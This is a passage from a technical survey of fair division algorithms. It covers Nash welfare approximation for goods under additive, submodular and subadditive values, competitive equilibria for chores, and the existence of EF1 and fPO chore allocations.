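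So the gap for equal weights lies between 1.189 and just under 1.445. No analysis that compares an algorithm only with this programme can prove a ratio below 1.189, although the known hardness results do not rule out a ratio of about 1.08.

The worst case needs many small goods that together are worth far more than any one of them. This cannot happen with lexicographic values, where each good is worth more to an agent than all the goods she ranks below it combined. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the gap is then exactly √2, about 1.414, for weighted agents, and they round the programme with a ratio of √2 + ε. Their proof also compares two divisions among copies of an agent, but it groups the copies into sets of at most three and shows that no set loses more than a factor of √2.

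### No guarantee of EF1, and no market prices

The envy argument in Feng and Li's proof concerns copies of one agent. It does not cover envy between agents with different values, and the allocation can violate EF1 even when all weights are equal. Take three agents and 21 goods:

| | Large good | Ten goods of type a | Ten goods of type b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 1 each | 0.9 each |
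| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

In one optimal solution, agent 3 gets all the goods of type b. Agents 1 and 2 each have the large good with weight 1/2 and the ten goods of type a with weight 1/2. The rounding gives one of them the large good and divides the goods of type a almost equally, so the other gets five or six of them. She values agent 3's bundle at 9, and we would have to remove four or five goods from it to end her envy.

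The prices αⱼ from the dual do not help. At the programme's optimum, each bundle with positive weight gives its agent the largest possible difference between the logarithm of its value and its price. In this instance, the large good can be priced at about 5.6 and the small goods at 0.1 each. Ten goods of type a give agent 2 a difference of log 10 − 1 = 1.30, but the five that she may get from the rounding give her only log 5 − 0.5 = 1.11. The condition applies to whole bundles, and the rounding splits them. In a Fisher market, the corresponding condition applies to each good separately, so it still holds after rounding.

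The exchange algorithm has a slightly worse ratio for Nash welfare but also gives approximate EF1 and efficiency. To restore some fairness after rounding, one can use the strongly polynomial algorithm in *Approximating Nash Social Welfare by Matching and Local Search* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2022). It turns any allocation into one that is ½-EFX (EFX if each agent's own bundle counts double) and keeps at least half of the Nash welfare. The algorithm works for equal weights and for all subadditive values, not just additive ones.

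### Submodular values: matching and local search

With submodular values, a good's worth to an agent depends on what else the agent has, so an algorithm asks for the values of particular bundles instead of reading one number per good. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings* (2019) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation ratio below e/(e − 1), about 1.58, even for a constant number of agents. Its algorithm for any number n of agents had a ratio that grew slightly faster than n.

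Li and Vondrák (2021), in *A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations*, found the first constant ratio, 380. They first give each agent one good, choosing the assignment with the largest product of values, and set these n goods aside. This protects against cases where a few goods matter far more than the rest. They then divide the remaining goods fractionally, round the shares, and reassign the goods they set aside, one per agent, in the best way. Limiting each agent to one of these goods reduces the Nash welfare by at most a factor of 3^(1/3), because an agent who would have had k of them keeps at least 1/k of their value.

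The fractional step uses the multilinear extension, which is the expected value of a random bundle that includes each good independently with probability equal to the agent's share of it. If two goods are worth 1 each and only 1 together, half of each is worth 3/4, because the random bundle is empty with probability 1/4. The algorithm increases shares in the direction that raises the sum of logarithms fastest. A single run is not accurate enough on a logarithmic scale, so the algorithm then halves all the shares and starts again, for as long as this brings a clear gain.

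Garg and colleagues got a much better ratio, 4 + ε, without any relaxation. They keep the two matching steps and replace everything in between with a local search:

1. Give each agent one good so that the product of the values is as large as possible, and set these goods aside.
2. Give all the remaining goods to one agent. Move one good at a time to another agent whenever this noticeably raises the product, over the agents who want any of these goods, of vᵢ(Rᵢ) + vᵢ(ℓᵢ). Here Rᵢ is agent i's current bundle and ℓᵢ is her favourite among the remaining goods.
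3. Hand out the goods from step 1 again, one per agent, to maximise the product of the final values.

The extra term vᵢ(ℓᵢ) keeps the product positive while some bundles are empty. Without it, the search would have no basis for choosing among starting moves. In the running example, step 1 might set aside goods 1 to 4. Good 5 then goes to agent 3 or agent 4, and moving it brings no gain. Step 3 gives each agent a good that she wants, which produces the MNW allocation.

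The proof of the ratio rescales each agent's values so that the best of three things is worth 1 to her: her bundle Rᵢ, her favourite good ℓᵢ, and the best set-aside good that she holds in an optimal allocation. It then has these steps:

- A lemma about matchings shows that step 3 achieves a Nash welfare of at least 1 on this scale, as if every agent could have the best of the three.
- Since no single move helps, adding the other goods in her optimal bundle to Rᵢ would give each agent at most 2 more on average. Rᵢ is worth at most 1, so these goods are worth at most 3 per agent on average.
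- The n set-aside goods are worth at most 1 each to their optimal holders, which adds at most 1 per agent on average.
- The optimal values therefore average at most 4, and their geometric mean cannot be larger.

An early version of the paper by Bei and colleagues lowers the bound for this local search to 3.914. The original bound would be tight only if ℓᵢ were worth as much as the whole bundle Rᵢ but no more than each of several goods in it, which is impossible for most agents at once.

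The algorithm of Garg and colleagues is deterministic and easy to program, but its guarantee is weaker when agents have unequal weights. The approximation ratio is then about e(nw + 2), where n is the number of agents and w is the largest share of the total weight held by any agent. With 100 agents, one of whom has half the total weight, the ratio is about 141.

### Submodular values: configurations

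The configuration programme removed the approximation ratio's dependence on the weights. Feng, Hu and colleagues used it in *Constant Approximation for Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations* (2024) to get a ratio of 233 + ε for all weights. Bei and colleagues lowered this to 3.56 + ε, which is also better than the ratio from local search for equal weights.

Solving the programme requires finding a bundle that is valuable for its price. For submodular values, unlike additive ones, the usual methods lose a factor of e/(e − 1) in this step. Bei and colleagues reduce the loss by trying all possibilities for the most valuable goods in the bundle, so that only the less valuable ones incur it. A constant number of such goods, depending on ε, is enough, but the running time is n raised to a power that grows with 1/ε.

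The rounding step must also handle goods that duplicate each other. The 2024 algorithm took the most valuable good from each of an agent's bundles, assigned these large goods by a random matching, and distributed the small goods separately. Bei and colleagues instead define an agent's large goods as the most valuable of all her shares, up to a total of one unit, as in the first group of Feng and Li's rounding. Every large good is then worth at least as much to her as any small one, so the total value of the small goods varies less around its mean, relative to the value of a large good.

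In a typical case, the analysis gives 1 + (e/(e − 1))², about 3.50. The 1 comes from the large goods. One factor of e/(e − 1) comes from solving the programme, and the other from drawing small goods independently instead of in the programme's bundles. A few goods of medium value raise the bound to 3.56, and Bei and colleagues solved the linear programmes for these cases by computer.

Given an exact solution to the programme, the rounding would lose a factor of at most 3.45, so the integrality gap is at most 3.45 for every choice of weights. With unequal weights the gap is at least 2^(log 2), about 1.617. The known hardness factor is slightly smaller, at 1.58, so no rounding of this programme could match it.

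### Subadditive values

Subadditive values are a wider class that includes all submodular ones. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for this class, an algorithm that only asks agents for the values of bundles needs exponentially many queries to achieve any ratio noticeably below n, even with equal weights. Algorithms for subadditive values instead use demand queries, which quote a price for each good and ask the agent for the bundle with the largest value minus cost.

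*A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) achieves a constant ratio for equal weights, though the constant is about 375,000. It reduces rounding for Nash welfare to an already studied problem, rounding the configuration programme with a constant-factor loss in the sum of values.

With unequal weights, no constant ratio is possible by comparison with the programme. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is proportional to

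Γ(w) = exp((log n − H(w))/2),

where H(w) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Their algorithm achieves a ratio proportional to Γ(w) too. Γ(w) is 1 for equal weights, about 2.2 for 100 agents when one has half the weight, and close to √n when one agent has almost all of it. The limit is not just a defect of the relaxation. Chen and colleagues show that, for any fixed polynomial number of queries, no algorithm can improve on Γ(w) by more than a factor of about √(log n). For submodular values, by contrast, the ratio of 3.56 holds however unequal the weights are.

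## Chores instead of goods

People also have to share unwanted tasks, such as housework, night shifts and teaching loads. Unlike unwanted goods, these chores can't be discarded. Let cᵢⱼ be agent i's disutility from doing all of chore j. The Fisher market now runs in reverse. Each chore j pays a wage pⱼ, and agent i must earn an amount Bᵢ, which she does by picking the chores with the least disutility per dollar. In equilibrium, every chore gets done exactly once. The outcome is Pareto optimal, and if everyone must earn the same amount, it is also envy-free, because any other agent's bundle would have earned her enough too.

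### Why the convex programme fails

The natural counterpart of the Eisenberg-Gale programme minimises Σᵢ Bᵢ log Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ is agent i's total cost. Its KKT conditions are

pⱼ ≤ Bᵢcᵢⱼ/Cᵢ, with equality whenever xᵢⱼ > 0.

These are the conditions for goods with the inequality reversed, and they describe the market correctly. By the same steps, agent i earns exactly Bᵢ and does only the chores that give her the least disutility per dollar earned.

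However, KKT conditions guarantee an optimum only for maximising a concave function or minimising a convex one, and here we minimise a concave function, the sum of logarithms. The sum falls to minus infinity when some agent does nothing. This allocation is not an equilibrium, because that agent earns nothing. Maximising the sum would be a convex problem, but it would tend to give chores to the people who dislike them most.

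Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) proved in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that the equilibria for chores are exactly the critical points of the product of costs on the part of the efficient frontier where every cost is positive. The efficient frontier is the set of cost combinations in which nobody's cost can be lowered without raising someone else's. The critical points can be local maxima or local minima, and there may be many of them.

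### Three equilibria with two chores

Suppose two agents must each earn $1 and have these costs:

| | Chore A | Chore B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 1 |

The market has three equilibria:

| Wages for A and B | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Costs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | A | B | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| $0.50 and $1.50 | A and a third of B | two thirds of B | 2 and 2/3 | 4/3 |
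| $1.50 and $0.50 | two thirds of A | B and a third of A | 2/3 and 2 | 4/3 |

When chore A pays $0.50 and chore B pays $1.50, agent 1 incurs two units of disutility per dollar earned on either chore, so she is willing to do both. Agent 2 incurs 2/3 of a unit per dollar on B and 6 units on A, so she does only B.

If agent 1 does A and a share t of B, the costs are 1 + 3t and 1 − t, and their product is 1 + 2t − 3t². The product rises from 1 at t = 0 to 4/3 at t = 1/3 and then falls to 0 at t = 1, where agent 1 does both chores. The equal-wage equilibrium is therefore a local minimum of the product, and the other two equilibria are local maxima. If the numbers were values for goods, there would be one equilibrium, in which each agent gets the good she values at 3.

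All three equilibria are envy-free and Pareto optimal, but they divide the gain from specialising very differently. Splitting both chores equally would give each agent a disutility of 2. With wages of $0.50 and $1.50, agent 1's disutility is still 2, and agent 2 gets the whole gain.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) gives a family of instances with n agents and n − 1 chores. Each of the first n − 1 agents specialises in a different chore, which costs her 1, while the others cost her 3. Every chore costs the last agent 1. For every non-empty set of q chores, there is an equilibrium in which the last agent does 1/(q + 1) of each chore in the set and the specialists do the rest. With 11 agents, this gives 1,023 equilibria, and the last agent's cost ranges from 1/2 to 10/11.

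One way to choose is to take the equilibrium with the largest product of costs on the frontier. This almost always singles out one combination of costs, although the two-chore example has a tie. But Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, under any rule that always picks a single efficient and envy-free division, a tiny change in the agents' costs sometimes causes a large change in the outcome.

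Some divisions involve both goods and chores. Suppose agent 1 has costs of 1 and 3 for two chores, agent 2 has costs of 2 and 1, and both value a third item at λ. If λ is above 2, both agents can gain overall by each doing the chore with the lower cost to her and taking half of the third item. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that in such cases the equilibrium values are unique and maximise the product of the agents' gains. If λ is below 2, at least one agent must lose, and the equilibria are again critical points of a product of losses. At λ = −1 the third item is also a chore, and there are four equilibria, in which the two agents' total costs are (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.83).

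### Approximate equilibria

Unlike with goods, raising the price of a chore that is in short supply can make the shortage worse. In the two-chore example, suppose A pays $0.90 and B pays $1.10. Agent 2 needs to do only 1/1.10 = 0.91 of B to earn her dollar, so some of B remains undone. If the wage for B rises to $1.20, she stops after 0.83 of it, and the shortage grows. Agent 1 would help only if B paid three times as much as A. Chaudhury and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed amount of work, which their labour market does not have.

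Minimising the sum of logarithms directly doesn't work either, because most methods drift towards allocations where some agent does nothing. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, avoid this by working with wages. Let μᵢ be the highest wage per unit of cost that any chore offers agent i, which is the largest pⱼ/cᵢⱼ. For wages that add up to the agents' total earnings, they consider

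Ψ(p) = −Σᵢ Bᵢ log μᵢ.

The equilibrium wages are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum of Ψ. In the two-chore example, if A pays p and B pays 2 − p, Ψ equals −log(p(2 − p)) for p between 0.5 and 1.5. It rises from 0 at p = 1 to log(4/3) = 0.288 at p = 0.5 and p = 1.5. Outside that range it falls, but never below −0.288. The three equilibria are at p = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and at each of them Ψ equals the logarithm of the product of costs.

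Their algorithm is a version of the Frank-Wolfe method. It replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current wages, solves the resulting linear programme, moves to the solution and repeats. It jumps straight to a wage of $0.50 for A if it starts from $0.90, and to $1.50 if it starts from $1.10. The starting wages therefore determine which agent ends up with a cost of 2.

For n agents, m chores and a permitted error of ε, the method needs at most about n/ε² linear programmes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier polynomial-time methods needed about n³/ε² or nm/ε² rounds and solved a harder convex programme in each. In experiments, the new method usually finished within 30 rounds, even with hundreds of agents. But the bound grows a hundredfold for each extra decimal digit of accuracy, whereas for goods the running time grows only with log(1/ε).

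### Exact equilibria and the class CLS

Exact equilibria are easy to find when there are few agents or few chores. With two agents, we can sort the m chores by the ratio of the agents' costs. In any efficient division, agent 1 does the chores at one end of the list and agent 2 does those at the other, with at most one chore split between them. The dividing point is either within one of the m chores or at one of the m − 1 boundaries between them, so there are at most 2m − 1 possible equilibria to check. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy extended this search to any fixed number of agents or chores, in strongly polynomial time.

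When the numbers of agents and chores can both grow, there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact equilibrium. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026) independently prove that the problem is complete for the class CLS. CLS, short for "continuous local search", contains the search problems that reduce to finding a point where small steps no longer improve a smooth function on a bounded region. It consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS, where PLS is the corresponding class for local search over discrete options.

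Completeness means that the problem belongs to CLS and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. One such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium in a congestion game, where players choose routes that slow down as more people use them. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist, and several standard cryptographic assumptions rule them out. The problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, however, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check.

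Both proofs start from a quadratic programme whose variables lie between 0 and 1. Finding a KKT point of such a programme is known to be CLS-complete. Liu and colleagues build a market in which the wage for chore j is proportional to 1 + txⱼ, where xⱼ is a variable of the programme and t is a small number. Since −log(1 + txⱼ) is approximately −txⱼ + t²xⱼ²/2, the logarithms in Ψ produce linear and quadratic terms. Extra agents and chores adjust these terms to match the programme, so any equilibrium gives a KKT point.

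Kroer and colleagues prove hardness using only two different earning requirements, 1 and a power of 2. Their result does not show hardness for equal requirements, on which envy-freeness relies. They also give a strongly polynomial algorithm for cost matrices of rank at most two. This covers, for example, chores that differ only in duration and dirtiness, if each agent's cost is a weighted sum of the two.

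The table compares the complexity of finding exact equilibria for goods and chores, following Liu and colleagues' summary. In an exchange market, agents start with items instead of budgets or earning requirements.

| Market | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, linear | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| Fisher, separable piecewise-linear | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Exchange, linear | polynomial time | PPAD-hard |

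### Whole chores and the loss of Nash welfare

For indivisible chores, EF1 means that any agent's envy can be eliminated by removing one chore from her own bundle. Round robin still achieves this, so the difficulty is combining EF1 with PO.

Nash welfare does not help with chores. If two agents share ten identical chores, minimising the product of their costs gives all ten to one agent, while EF1 requires five each. Maximising the product splits them evenly, but in the two-chore example it gives each agent the chore that costs her 3.

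*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) proves that no welfarist rule for chores can keep envy within any constant factor, even after removing any fixed number of chores. A version of the earlier argument about identical goods shows why exact guarantees fail. If a continuous rule always splits identical chores almost evenly, it can depend only on the product of the agents' costs. It must also favour lower costs, and therefore a lower product. But then it would choose a split of 15 to 5 over an even split of 10 to 10, because the product is 75 instead of 100.

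With two agents, we can handle chores by treating exemption from a chore as a good. One agent's exemption is the other's chore, so maximising the product of the disutilities that the agents avoid gives an allocation that is EF1 and PO. With n agents, each chore creates n − 1 exemptions, and no agent can use more than one. Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace the differences between goods and chores to this limit.

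Eckart and colleagues give another rule for two agents, which takes each agent's cost as a fraction of her cost for all the chores and minimises the sum of the squares of these fractions. Minimising the sum of p-th powers also gives EF1 and PO for any p above 2. With n ≥ 3 agents, however, using any power below n can produce an allocation that violates even PROP1. Whether some larger power always works is open.

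### How Mahara settled the question

The price-guided exchange method for goods stops because the price of the cheapest bundle never falls. With chores, price changes and transfers can move such measures of progress in opposite directions, so nobody could prove that a similar method stops. Researchers found EF1 and PO allocations only in special cases, such as three agents or costs that take only two values. The general question stayed open for nearly a decade, even for four agents, until Mahara (2025) proved in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* that an EF1 and fPO allocation always exists for additive costs.

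The proof gives each agent i a positive weight wᵢ and assigns each chore j to an agent for whom wᵢcᵢⱼ is lowest. This lowest value is the chore's price pⱼ. Any such allocation is fPO, because it minimises a weighted sum of costs. The allocation is price envy-free up to one chore (pEF1) if every agent's bundle, without its highest-priced chore, has a total price no higher than that of any other agent's bundle. As with goods, pEF1 implies EF1. The remaining task is to choose the weights and break ties so that the allocation is pEF1.

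The instance with four equilibria shows how this works. The costs for chores a, b and c are 1, 3 and 1 for agent 1, and 2, 1 and 1 for agent 2. Agent 1 has weight w and agent 2 has weight 1 − w. When w is close to 0, agent 1 does everything and agent 2 is price envy-free, and when w is close to 1 the roles are reversed. For each agent, the weights at which that agent is price envy-free under some way of breaking ties form a closed set. The two sets together cover the whole interval, so they must overlap. The overlap is at w = 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which correspond to the four equilibria for divisible chores.

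At w = 1/2, all three chores have a price of 1/2. Agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b, and either can take c. Whoever takes c has price envy towards the other agent, but the allocation is pEF1 either way. At w = 1/4, the prices of a, b and c are 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4. Agent 1 gets a and c, and either agent can take b. The allocation is pEF1 if agent 2 takes b, but not if agent 1 does, because she then has all the chores.

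For n agents, Mahara finds the weights with the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) lemma, which is related to the fixed-point theorems that economists use to prove that market equilibria exist. The lemma guarantees weights under which each agent is price envy-free for some way of breaking ties, though different agents may need different tie-breaks. A discrete algorithm then combines these tie-breaks into one allocation. A tiny change to the costs ensures that the ties form a graph without cycles and that at most n − 1 chores are tied. The algorithm passes these chores along paths of tied agents and reaches a pEF1 allocation in O(n³) rounds.

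The whole proof therefore uses prices, but only its last stage is an efficient procedure. The KKM lemma shows that suitable weights exist without giving a fast way to find them. Keeping fPO for the original costs needs another non-constructive step, in which the changes to the costs shrink to zero. No polynomial-time method is known for finding a suitable starting allocation. If there were one, Mahara's algorithm would find an EF1 and PO allocation in polynomial time.

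For a fixed number of agents, a search can find an allocation that is both EF1 and fPO without using the lemma. After the small change to the costs, every fPO allocation corresponds to one of at most (2m − 1)^(n(n−1)/2) graphs that link agents to the chores they do. A computer can list these graphs, keep those that assign each chore to one agent, and test the resulting allocations for EF1. Mahara's theorem guarantees that at least one will pass. With 20 chores, the bound is 59,319 graphs for three agents and about 3.5 billion for four.

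### A shorter proof and mixed items

*Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Barman and Verma, 2025) simplifies the discrete stage. Its algorithm needs at most n rounds instead of about n³, and each round settles one more agent's envy. The paper still relies on the KKM lemma, so the weights remain hard to find.

Their proof also covers mixtures of goods and chores, where EF1 and fPO are not always compatible. They prove that an fPO allocation always exists in which each agent can end her envy of any other agent by adding one item to her own bundle or removing one from it. For chores alone, this is EF1. A variant of the guarantee allows changes only to the envied bundle, and for goods alone it is EF1.

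*Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same lemma to agents with unequal entitlements. It proves that there is always an fPO allocation in which any envy between two agents, adjusted for their entitlements, would end if a single item were moved from one to the other. Whether EF1 and plain PO are always compatible for mixed items is still open, even with equal entitlements. An approach that produces only fPO allocations cannot settle this in general, because some instances have no allocation that is both EF1 and fPO.
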